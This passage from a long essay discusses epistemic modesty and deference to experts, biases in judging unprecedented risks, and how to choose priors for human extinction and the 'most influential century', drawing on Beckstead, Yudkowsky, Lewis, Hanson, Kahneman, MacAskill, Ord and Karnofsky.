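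Dai suspected that most professional cryptographers privately thought such systems were hopeless. The firm that sold BD+ had no reason to mention this. The companies had presumably consulted other experts, but breaking the system may have required a skill only a handful of people had. A consultant who couldn't break it would have been embarrassed to add that somebody else probably could.

Dai's remedy was to treat the consultants' approval as evidence and ask how likely they would have been to approve a weak system. Suppose they would approve a secure system 90% of the time and a weak one 80% of the time. Their approval then has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, so an executive who initially thought the system 30% likely to be secure should raise that estimate only to about 33%. Dai acknowledged that this method makes it dangerously easy to explain away any expert opinion you dislike.

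Beckstead answered that the executives lacked the opinions of some specialists but still had access to elite common sense, because they could have described their plan to a broad group of capable people and asked their opinion. Dai replied that such a group would probably have told them to hire expert consultants, which the executives had already done. He thought learning about probability and common biases would have helped them more, because they could then have seen that their consultants might have written the same reports about a weak system.

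Yudkowsky worried that Beckstead was committing a version of the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone defends a generalization about a group by saying that the exceptions aren't true members. He asked why Beckstead would consult a broad group of clever people about copy protection, when the obvious experts are cryptographers. He suspected that Beckstead had chosen the group because it might have produced the better answer, and joked that one could always work out the right answer first and then pick an elite that agreed with it.

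To show how much freedom Beckstead's rules leave, Yudkowsky imagined selecting the physicists who accept the many-worlds interpretation and asking them about AI. He considered this a sensible way to find good reasoners, but someone else might see it as picking the gullible ones. Beckstead said it would break his rules, because few people accept belief in many worlds as a sign of trustworthiness. Yudkowsky thought that if applying the rules took this much judgment, it would be more honest to tell people to make their best guess about whom to trust.

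Beckstead is right on the narrow charge. His essay recommended a broad group from the beginning, and he admitted that this group would probably have given the executives the wrong answer. Someone redefining the elite to avoid embarrassment would not have accepted that result. The charge is stronger against his treatment of religion, where he relied on scientists and on people who had thought unusually carefully, after a broader group seemed likely to give an answer he rejected.

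But the executives could follow his advice and still buy a worthless system. He could add that trustworthy people would accept Dai's reasoning about the consultants once they heard it, so his framework would recommend it too. But Dai's conclusion would then come from examining what the consultants had to gain, and the elite's opinion would only confirm it.

### Who gains by correcting a mistake

Yudkowsky developed this kind of reasoning into a general theory in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argues that whether you should trust a prevailing opinion depends on whether people who know better can gain by correcting it. A large company's share price is hard to beat because anyone who spots a mistake in it can make money by trading, and their trades correct the mistake. It is harder to profit from knowing that house prices are too high. You can decline to buy, but you can't easily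 bet against a whole city's houses, so the mistake may last for years.

Public institutions can be even less like the stock market. Economists who criticised the Bank of Japan convinced Yudkowsky that it was creating too little money and that this was costing the country a great deal. The bank's officials knew far more economics than he did, but they wouldn't get rich by choosing a better policy, and nobody outside could make money by fixing it. When the bank later changed course, he took the results as support for its critics. His other main example is his wife's winter depression. The usual light box had not cured it, so he filled their home with far more bulbs than the treatment normally involves. He had found no published trial of this, but he reports that it worked.

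He traces such failures to a few common causes. The people who make a decision may not benefit from getting it right, or those who know better may have no way to convince them. Sometimes everyone follows a bad practice because no one would benefit from abandoning it alone. If Dai is right about the Blu-ray case, the people who had the knowledge gained nothing by passing it on.

Opinions about the far future get very little correction of this kind. If humanity dies out in 2090, nobody will be rewarded for giving the right probability in 2026. People not yet born can't vote for politicians who protect them, and academics who study extinction can't wait for the outcome and then publish proof that they were right. So on Yudkowsky's theory, most people's expectation that humanity will survive is weaker evidence than a share price or an engineer's opinion of a bridge.

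But the theory doesn't support any particular alternative. Nobody gains much by correcting Yudkowsky's estimates either. A writer who warns of extinction may attract readers and donors whether or not she is right, just as a company that dismisses the danger may attract investors. Someone who gives the common view less weight for this reason still has to answer Beckstead's question of how reliable that view is "compared to me".

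### The case for deferring anyway

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who studied catastrophic biological risks, gave a thorough defence of deference in 2017 and went further than Beckstead. He argued that on almost every question you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of another person equally well placed to judge, and much less than an expert's. He starts from the equal-weight view of disagreement between peers. He adds that someone who averages her opinion with others' and then moves back towards her own counts her reasons twice, because they had already determined the opinion she put into the average.

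Much of his argument concerns people who explain why the experts are wrong. He asks them, "How are you better?" Showing that economists have political biases isn't enough, because amateurs have political biases too and know less economics. Even when a bias affects only the experts, they may still be more reliable than amateurs. Drug companies want their trials to succeed, for example, but a good result is easier to get with a drug that works. Even if professional philosophers were hopeless on some subject, a dissenter would still have to explain why other intelligent people who had thought about it for years disagreed with her.

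If a person thinks she has an argument the experts have missed, Lewis recommends publishing it. A strong argument should change the minds of many experts who read it. If it doesn't, she should conclude that it was weaker than she thought.

He accepts that some dissenters do better than chance. He compares them to investors in start-up companies, who can have large successes even though most of their choices fail. If experts are wrong in 5% of the cases where someone challenges them, but in 20% of the cases where a particular critic does, her objection should raise the probability of a mistake from 5% to 20%. That may justify a careful investigation, but everyone, including the critic, should still expect the experts to be right.

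Lewis wasn't impressed by the evidence in Yudkowsky's book. The argument about Japan came from a recognised economist, the experiment with light had one patient, and Yudkowsky also reported a failure involving the diet theories of the journalist Gary Taubes. Lewis credited Yudkowsky's wider circle with one large success, taking AI seriously early on. Others thought the circle's record was strong and was an argument against modesty. Carl Shulman, who knew Yudkowsky's work well, saw some striking successes but thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often institutions and academic fields are dysfunctional.

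A more general worry is that if everyone deferred, nobody would discover anything. Muehlhauser asked whether the philosopher David Hume was justified in 1740 in being confident of views that most educated people rejected until the early twentieth century. Deference could also have slowed the recognition that slavery was wrong. Lewis replied that deference also protects people from mistaken moral enthusiasms, which he thought were more common. That is hard to establish, because people have to judge past movements by their present moral views.

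Lewis's answer on discovery is close to Beckstead's advice to keep track of your own impressions separately. You can pursue an idea because of your own impression and still make decisions using your *all-things-considered credence*, which also takes account of what everyone else thinks. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who spent his career arguing for an unorthodox monetary policy but wrote that if he were made dictator, he should adopt the consensus policy instead. Yudkowsky had been sympathetic to Sumner's school of economics, so he was more willing to act on its conclusions than Sumner was.

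Double counting can distort an average when people report only the opinions they reached after deferring to others. Suppose Adam's impression is 80% and Beatrice's is 40%, and she moves to 60% after hearing his. Charlie, whose impression is 40%, then asks them both. If Beatrice reports her impression, the average of the three is about 53%. If she reports 60% instead, the average is 60%, because Charlie has counted part of Adam's opinion twice.

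### Does modesty undermine itself?

Deference is especially hard to avoid for people who hold many controversial views. In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, the philosopher Christensen (2026) imagines a colleague, Jocko, who has strong opinions on many disputed questions. A 2020 survey of philosophers found that two chosen at random would probably disagree on about half of 100 questions. If Jocko is right about most of his controversial opinions, he must be extremely lucky or exceptionally talented, and it would be immodest of him to be confident of either.

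The survey allows a rough estimate of how often philosophers are right. Suppose every question had two possible answers and every philosopher had the same independent chance, *a*, of getting each one right. Two philosophers would then disagree with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), which is one half only if *a* is one half. A disagreement rate of one half would therefore mean that they did no better than tossing coins. If each question had three possible answers, and the two wrong ones were equally tempting, the same rate would allow them to be right about two-thirds of the time. Either way, Jocko should be cautious, as should anyone whose case for the importance of the far future depends on several disputed philosophical claims.

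But modesty is itself a disputed philosophical claim, so a modest person shouldn't be very confident in it. Lewis noticed that few philosophers accept a version as strong as his, and he asked for an exception for beliefs about modesty. Elga had already proposed a similar exception for his own view. Christensen finds such exceptions hard to reconcile with the reasons for being modest, since people are as fallible about rationality as about anything else.

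Christensen describes a student who defers to more experienced students and comes to doubt that deferring is rational. She keeps deferring because she expects it to make her beliefs more accurate. Christensen thinks it can be rational to hold beliefs that you suspect are irrational, although he doesn't think their expected accuracy is the general reason. If he is right, the objection doesn't show that people should stop deferring, but it does show that someone who defers can't be certain that Yudkowsky's way of forming beliefs is worse.

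### Where a prior came from

Two people who have shared all their evidence may still disagree because they started from different priors. Robin Hanson argued in 2006 that this excuse is harder to use than it looks. People don't choose their first priors. They get them from their genes, their upbringing and the culture they happen to be born into. Hanson asks what a person should think about the process that gave her one prior and gave someone else another. He calls her opinion before she takes account of who received which prior a *pre-prior*, and he requires the two to fit together:

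my prior for a claim = my pre-prior for the claim, given that I received this prior and you received yours

For example, suppose two sisters disagree about whether humanity will survive the century only because one of them inherited a more cheerful temperament. Neither thinks the genes for cheerfulness have anything to do with humanity's survival. Learning which sister inherited them therefore shouldn't change the probability of survival, and if the sisters began with the same pre-prior, both should return to it. To keep her own prior, a sister has to believe that whatever gave it to her was more likely to do so if the prior was correct. Hanson's paper, *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, is named for this requirement.

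Yudkowsky could accept this and reply that his opinion came from studying the arguments and learning about common biases, which have some connection with the truth. If so, his opinion rests on evidence that he can try to share. But it may also have other causes. Someone who grew up reading science fiction might find machine takeover easy to believe, and a sceptic who has spent her life in a safe and prosperous country might find it hard to believe, whether or not it was going to happen. Under Hanson's condition, each should discount the part of their confidence that they would have had either way. In practice, neither can measure that part, and each will probably notice it more easily in the other.

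### Deferring to one's own circle

People who reject mainstream opinion often defer heavily to one another. Partly for this reason, Beckstead was cautious about his own circle. Its members had chosen thoughtful people to learn from, but they had probably joined because they already shared its biases. Lewis complained more strongly that members almost revered a few "thought leaders". One reader disagreed, saying that the effective altruists he knew argued constantly and shared few views that such leaders could have imposed.

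When members of a group defer to one thinker, the group can seem much surer than its members would be separately, even though deferring can look modest because each member gives up some of her own opinion. Suppose that a hundred people study the danger from AI and their own impressions average 5%. Each then gives 90% of the weight to an admired thinker who puts the danger at 50%, and 10% to her own impression. Their stated probabilities will average 45.5%. An outsider would see a hundred intelligent people who nearly agree, though almost all of that figure comes from one person. The same could happen among sceptics who take their view from a famous scientist.

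Modesty in Beckstead's or Lewis's sense requires her to also give weight to capable people outside the group, including those who find its conclusions ridiculous. If she excludes them because they disagree, she is using the group's conclusions to decide who is qualified to judge them.

### Telling a good exception from self-flattery

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that a person can sometimes be right to disagree with most experts. They disagree about how she can recognise such a case before anyone knows the outcome. Yudkowsky suggests looking at what the experts gain by being right, but a determined critic can find bad incentives in almost any field. Lewis suggests checking whether experts change their minds when they read her argument, but if they don't, she can blame bad incentives for that too. Beckstead advises choosing the trustworthy people in advance, which is harder to abuse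 but may lead her to a group that knows little about the subject.

Shulman suggested a more laborious check before deciding that experts are wrong. A critic should find out how those who disagree with her would answer her, and whether they claim to know something she doesn't. He thought Yudkowsky had done enough of this for many worlds, because the physicists who work on the question mostly know one another's arguments and don't claim to have important arguments that outsiders haven't heard. He had seen nothing comparable from Yudkowsky on nutrition.

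This check can expose an exception that rests on ignorance of the other side. It is less useful when the critic has heard every reply and still finds them all weak, because she would report the same thing whether she was right or overrating her own judgment. On many questions, the two sides could make a bet and wait for the result, but if humans went extinct, no one would be alive to settle the bet.

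## Are intuitions reliable about events nobody has lived through?

All four positions depend on how far people can trust their sense of what is plausible. Lycan trusts his memory of breakfast over any premise about the nature of time, and Karnofsky trusts his brain to draw on more reference classes than he could name. Yudkowsky gives such impressions much less weight when the question is whether humanity will survive. Psychologists know a fair amount about when people's hunches are accurate, mostly from studying people who soon find out whether they were right.

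### When to trust a hunch

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts who make excellent decisions by intuition. They expected to disagree when they compared their findings, but they agreed about most things. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes a skilled hunch as recognition, in which something about a situation brings back a pattern from memory. Developing this skill requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues, and enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

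Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Experienced stock traders have no comparable skill at picking shares, because prices already reflect public information.

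Sometimes the environment is regular but people have had no chance to learn its patterns. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters facing a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of the building's supports. An engineered pandemic or a new kind of AI may be similar, with real warning signs that nobody has seen often enough to recognise.

The far future probably fails the first condition as well. Kahneman and Klein think large-scale history is too complex for anyone to forecast over the long term, and they cite a study in which political experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They point out that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how.

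Everyone who has expected humanity to survive another year has been right, but this is poor feedback for intuitions about extinction risk. If the risk were one in a thousand every year, a person would still have a 92% chance of seeing humanity survive for 80 years. A lifetime of safety is therefore only about 1.08 times as probable with no risk as with a one-in-a-thousand annual risk. Centuries of survival are better evidence, but people know about them from history, not from experience that could have trained their intuitions.

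Feeling certain about an intuition doesn't show that it is reliable either. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Professionals can also be skilled at one task and poor at a closely related one. This is a problem for Beckstead, because success in business or science mostly shows good judgment in areas with feedback, and people who succeed there may have no special insight into extinction.

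### Why the unprecedented seems absurd

People who lack the skill to answer a question often answer an easier one without noticing. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, thinks people do this when they judge the danger of human extinction. They judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called *availability*. No one can remember humanity going extinct, so extinction seems less likely than it is.

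His main evidence comes from floods. People on flood plains often refuse insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily, though some may simply expect the government to rescue them. One researcher suggested that people treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams and levees prevent smaller floods, which seems to make people feel safe enough to take fewer precautions, and average yearly damage rises as a result. On this account, the feeling that extinction is absurd mostly reflects what people have experienced.

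The lack of past examples is some evidence that an event is rare, but it doesn't make the event nearly impossible. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million because it sounds ridiculous. People can still be sure that they have hands, since they are almost never wrong about such things.

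### Birds, drinking water and a city of a million

Intuitions are also unreliable about scale. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. This failure is called *scope neglect*, or scope insensitivity in Beckstead's terminology.

Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and respond to that image, however many birds are at stake. Another explanation is that people have a fixed sum in mind for the environment and offer it to any environmental cause. If so, their answers are weak evidence of how much they value birds.

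A study of drinking water is harder to explain that way. People would pay $3.78 to deal with a risk of 0.004 deaths a year per 1,000 people, and $15.23 when the risk was about 600 times as high. If everyone paid these sums each year and the risk disappeared, they would spend about $945,000 per death avoided in the first case and $6,300 in the second.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. One group first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of a million people. The median answer for extinction was 20% without the comparison and 9.5% with it. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so someone who cared only about the number of deaths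 and would give the city top priority at 10% should do the same for humanity at about 1 in 80,000. The comparison lowered people's answers by much less than this reasoning implies, and it didn't change how they ranked extinction against issues like healthcare.

In another experiment with 568 Americans, some took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying the probability of an event by its consequences. Their median threshold was 20%, compared with 22% for the others, but their median estimate of the risk itself was 5%, compared with 12%. An estimate that a short lesson can change that much probably had little basis.

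Among other participants in the research by Coleman and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. People who found extinction absurd would hardly have given such high numbers. In an earlier study that used different wording, only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. It is therefore hard to say what the common-sense prior for extinction is, or whether most people have a settled one.

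### Is extinction uniquely bad?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between the first two was greater, but he thought the difference between the last two was much greater because only extinction would end humanity's future.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction with 1,251 British adults and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They lowered the death toll in the near-extinction case from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and near-extinction or between near-extinction and extinction. The table gives the share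 who chose the second, as Parfit did.

| Version of the question | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile and kills nobody | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants will have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

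Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term loss. The results mostly fit this explanation, though the increase among Americans in the sterilization version was not statistically significant. Among 196 Oxford students, the share who agreed with Parfit rose from 37% in the basic version to 77% in the version with a wonderful future. Among people who worked on existential risk or cared most about it, 24 of 28 agreed with him without any reminder.

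Participants may have guessed from the reminder which answer the researchers wanted. They also read in it that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people, which some participants who didn't get the reminder may have doubted. The version with a wonderful future changes the facts even more, so people who changed their answer there weren't necessarily correcting a mistake. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans disagreed with Parfit. Some of them had probably overlooked the future, while others may have considered it and cared more about the people who would die.

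Participants who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people to his view, but they say this needs more research.

### Biases that make catastrophe too easy to believe

Availability can also make people overestimate a danger. People asked about causes of death wrongly guessed that homicide killed more people than diabetes, and their errors closely matched how often newspapers reported each cause. Human extinction has never happened, but films and novels often depict it. Yudkowsky complains that journalists mention the *Terminator* films in stories about AI almost as if the films were historical examples. Films can also make a danger seem sillier, as when Carlsmith laughed and asked about *I, Robot*.

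Detail has a similar effect. At a forecasting congress in the early 1980s, one group of professional analysts judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them is alone, a mistake called the *conjunction fallacy*. The scenario that Pinker quoted against Alexander includes a date, biological weapons and drones, and each of these details makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen as described.

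Reassuring stories can be too detailed as well. If humanity's safety depends on seven independent safeguards, each 90% likely to work, the chance that they all work is only 48%. If humanity faces seven independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 52%. Yudkowsky reports that people tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. They may therefore find one vivid story of disaster too convincing and still underestimate the chance that something will go badly wrong.

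People who know little about a technology tend to judge its risks and benefits by a single good or bad feeling. Yudkowsky admits he once did this with AI. He expected greater benefits from it than from any other technology, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". After studying AI in more detail, he expected roughly the same benefits but was much more worried. Davies and Roy-Stang discuss how biases could affect the public's view of AI, and describe attitudes ranging from total support to total opposition.

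No one has measured whether these biases together make people too worried about extinction or not worried enough. Yudkowsky warns that learning about biases can make someone worse at reasoning if she looks for them only in people she disagrees with. Someone worried about extinction can accuse a sceptic of scope neglect, and the sceptic can accuse her of the conjunction fallacy.

### Moral intuitions as noisy data

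How bad extinction would be is partly a moral question, and no later event will show who was right. In his dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) treats moral intuitions as measurements that contain errors. A moral theory is like a curve a scientist fits to data. She could draw a curve through every point, but it would usually predict badly because it would fit the errors too. The more error she expects, the more she should rely on what she believed before measuring, and the more willing she should be to accept a simple curve that misses some points.

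Collecting more intuitions helps much less if they share an error. Beckstead thinks moral intuitions are often like a compass that someone has reset to point slightly east, so taking more readings won't correct the error. As evidence, he cites appalling practices that whole societies once accepted, experiments on bias, and firm moral convictions that contradict one another.

Suppose the rest of your evidence favours a moral theory by 4 to 1 over its rival, but the theory conflicts with an intuition of a kind that is right 60% of the time. The intuition is 1.5 times as probable if the rival is true, so the theory falls from 80% to about 73%. Five such intuitions, if independent, would lower it from 80% to about 35%. If all five come from the same source of error, they count as one, and the theory stays at about 73%. A single intuition of a kind that is right 90% of the time would lower it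 from 80% to about 31%.

Beckstead trusts most intuitions but can override some. He is most suspicious of a judgment that matches a known bias, even if it doesn't feel biased. He also thinks a good counterexample can refute a theory. For example, average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average well-being, implies that a hell improves if it gains many more people who suffer slightly less than those already there. Almost everyone is sure that adding miserable people is bad, and the theory's supporters probably never meant to deny it.

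Beckstead argues that known biases would lead people to undervalue the far future, so it isn't surprising that few consider it overwhelmingly important. This argument can be reconciled with his advice to start from elite common sense if people would accept a correction for those biases. They might accept one for scope neglect, which he had found they readily admit to, but they might still reject a correction large enough to make the far future matter more than nearly everything else.

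Beckstead's case for the far future also extends ordinary intuitions to enormous numbers. In the Global Priorities Project's *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, he argues that conserving resources for 100 times as many future people seems 100 times as important. He generalises this into a *Principle of Scale*, by which helping *N* people is *N* times as good as helping one. A commenter replied that the principle is well justified in ordinary cases but that those justifications may not apply in strange ones. Beckstead answered that the principle was the natural extrapolation and that he would give it the most weight.

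Fitting a curve shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose that the value of helping *N* people is not *N* but

*N* ÷ (1 + *N* ÷ 10¹²)

which levels off at a trillion. For everyone alive today, the two formulas differ by less than 1%, so ordinary intuitions could hardly tell them apart. For 10¹⁶ people, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a conservative estimate of how many could live in the future, the second gives a value about 10,000 times lower. Beckstead can say that the first formula is simpler and that he sees no good reason for the value to level off. But simplicity and hunches about which theories are likely are part of his prior, and nobody has been able to check those against moral outcomes either.

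### Does explicit argument do any better?

If intuition is unreliable about extinction, explicit argument might be more reliable, and there is some evidence for this from other fields. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgments with mechanical methods such as statistical formulas. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies and about equally well in 65, while the experts did better in only 8. A formula can use weak cues that people miss, and it always gives the same answer for the same facts.

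But to build such a formula, people need many similar cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions that won't soon change. They have none of these for human extinction. An argument about extinction usually has premises such as "the machines will act on long-term goals", and someone has to judge how plausible each premise is. Researchers can test the AI systems that exist, but they have to guess how closely later systems will resemble them. Writing the argument out makes these guesses easier to criticise, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

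Other parts of explicit reasoning have a much better record. Multiplication works for eight billion people as well as for eight, so it is reasonable to trust it over a feeling that barely changes with the number of deaths. Equally reliable is the rule that a detailed story can't be more probable than a less detailed version of it. Astronomers can check their predictions of an asteroid's path, even though they have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation.

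Distrusting a gut reaction justifies only removing the influence it had. Suppose a woman puts the risk of some catastrophe at 2%, having counted its absurdity as evidence against it with a likelihood ratio of 5. If she decides that her sense of the absurd is worthless on this subject, she should return to about 9%. To go higher she needs evidence for the catastrophe, and she may be no better at judging the strength of an unfamiliar argument than she was at judging its conclusion.

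Kahneman and Klein recommend the *premortem* for plans that people feel too sure about. A team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. Someone convinced that humanity is doomed could imagine that it is 2100 and people are doing well, and then list what the argument got wrong. A sceptic could imagine the opposite. Each would probably find objections worth checking, but neither should judge how likely the story is by how easily it came to mind.

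## How improbable is an existential catastrophe before the detailed arguments?

People who find human extinction far-fetched often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In Bayesian terms, a claim with a very low prior needs evidence with a very high likelihood ratio. Raising a claim's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 requires a ratio of 11, but raising it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 requires about 11,000. For comparison, the philosopher William MacAskill notes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a ratio of about 3, and that statisticians regard 100 as decisive. A few good independent arguments might supply a ratio of 11, but it is hard to see what could supply 11,000 for an event nobody has observed.

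So much depends on the prior, and the maxim doesn't help us choose one. People usually take a prior from a *reference class*, a set of past cases they think resemble the one in question. Human extinction somewhat resembles the extinction of other species, the disasters of earlier centuries and earlier fears about technology, and each comparison gives a different prior.

### What humanity's survival shows

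*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very surprising if asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards often wiped out species like ours. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out how large the natural risk could be. If the yearly risk is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is

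e^(−*μt*)

If the natural risk of human extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 0.1% a century, the chance would have been about 10%, so the true risk is probably below this level too. If the two-million-year record of the whole genus *Homo* counts, the natural risk is probably below about 0.01% a century.

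This reasoning may be biased, because people will always find that their ancestors survived, however dangerous the past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters by modelling the time a species needs to become able to study its own history. Suppose that extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and that this ability takes a million years on average, but can arise early by luck. The few species that gain it will mostly do so within about 1,000 years, before they die out, and will look back on a much shorter past than ours. In this model, correcting for survivorship raises the limits on the risk by less than a factor of two. Our record of survival would be worthless as evidence only if the ability always took the same time, nearly 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because chance plays some part in almost all biological and cultural change.

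They offer no such reassurance about dangers our ancestors didn't face. By the standard that gave 1 in 87,000, the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons rule out only a yearly risk above roughly 3%, which would add up to about 95% over a century. Using 0.1% a century as a prior for extinction from all causes therefore assumes, as one side of the dispute does, that the new dangers add very little.

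### Is this the most influential century?

MacAskill bases his prior on future centuries as well as past ones. In an online essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he considered the claim that someone who wants to improve the long-run future can do more good by spending money directly now than at any other time. He supposed a 0.01% chance that civilisation lasts a trillion years, which gives an expected million centuries, only one of which can be the most influential. Because early centuries may matter more, he counted only the first tenth of them and arrived at a prior of 1 in 100,000.

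In his 2020 paper, he bases the prior on the number of people. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that you are among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million, and raising that chance to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11 million.

A low prior isn't always an obstacle to belief. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but people who see that order are right to believe it. MacAskill thinks the claim about our century is more like seeing the whole pack dealt in perfect order, which should make us suspect that it wasn't shuffled. In the case of our century, the suspicion is that we have reasoned badly. People notice what is happening around them more than what happened long ago, and those who want action on extinction have a motive to find the risk high.

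MacAskill also estimated how strong the evidence could be. People living through the birth of Christianity, the Reformation or the world wars might have had good reasons to think that everything depended on their own time. If people in one century in a hundred would have had evidence as impressive as ours, the likelihood ratio of our evidence is at most 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. His own posterior was between 0.1% and 1%, though he called it made-up and unstable.

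Toby Ord replied in the comments that the prior does most of the work in this argument and that MacAskill had chosen the wrong one. Extinction can happen only once, and so can an event that fixes humanity's values for good, so an early occurrence rules out a later one. The prior should therefore fall as time goes on. A standard way to make it fall is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has not happened in *n* periods, its chance of happening in the next is

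1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has been around for 2,000 centuries, which gives a prior of about 1 in 2,000 for an existential catastrophe in the coming century. Ord would rather count lives than years. About one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so by that measure the coming century is more like a twentieth of human history, and the prior is about 5%. His preferred variant of the rule gives 2.5%.

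| Starting point | Claim | Prior | Ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, counting people | You are among the million most influential people to come | 1 in 100 million | about 11 million |
| MacAskill, counting centuries | This century is the most influential | 1 in 100,000 | about 11,000 |
| Ord, counting centuries | Extinction or a permanent fixing of values happens this century | 1 in 2,000 | about 220 |
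| Ord, counting lives | The same | 1 in 40 to 1 in 20 | about 2 to 4 |

MacAskill objected that Laplace's rule would have made the first human 50% confident of being the strongest person who would ever live. The result also depends on when the counting starts. Counting centuries from the start of farming gives about 1%, and counting from the industrial revolution gives more than 20%. Ord answered that he would use the rule only where the length of the future is unknown or an early event prevents later ones, and that his main point was that the prior should fall. A third commenter said neither approach would have predicted the past well. A uniform prior would have made it extremely improbable that humans would reach the Moon within their first million years, while a prior like Ord's would have made it improbable that they would take so long.

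Ord also complained that MacAskill's method proves too much, because it makes extinction in the next century almost impossible simply by assuming a long future. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, gives this objection a precise form. Let *N* be the number of people still to come, in millions. Someone unsure of *N* should not work out its average and then take 1 ÷ *N*. She should work out 1 ÷ *N* for each possible future and average the results, and the short futures dominate that average. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, the prior of being among the million most influential is at least

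0.1 × (1 ÷ 7,700)

or about 1 in 77,000. With a trillion trillion people to come, MacAskill's figure was 1 in a million trillion, which is smaller by thirteen orders of magnitude.

MacAskill defined his claim as having two parts, that we are exceptionally influential and that a vast future follows. Someone who expects extinction this century denies the second part, as does someone who thinks the risk will stay high forever. So his argument alone can't show that extinction is improbable. It counts against the more hopeful view that humanity is in great danger now but will be safe for billions of years if it gets through. Many people who work on existential risk hold this view, so the argument still matters to them.

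MacAskill has since changed his mind somewhat. An interview with him by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, has a section headed "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". His *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century's technological progress in a few years. Someone who really held a prior of 1 in 100 million could not change their mind much on the kind of evidence available, so he probably no longer trusts that prior.

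### Karnofsky and the reaction "that's too wild"

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky tried more generally to explain such disbelief. By transformative AI he mostly meant systems that could automate nearly all the human work that advances science and technology. He gave it more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He had at first found such forecasts too wild to believe, and he suggested that this reaction usually reflects a rough prior. People doubt a founder who says her company will be the next Google, for example, because they think of the enormous number of start-ups that weren't. He then looked for priors that might explain disbelief about AI and asked how much evidence each one would require.

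MacAskill argues that a century picked at random has a far lower chance of being the most important one than the 15% to 30% Karnofsky gives ours. Karnofsky replies that this century is plainly unusual, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history and can't keep growing at the present rate for more than another 80 centuries or so. If humanity is going to start spreading across the galaxy some time in the next 1,000 centuries, he gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being when it starts. He admits that this leaves a burden of proof. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to his 15% to 30% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430. His signs that the century is special also overlap, since rapid growth and rapid scientific progress are largely the same event.

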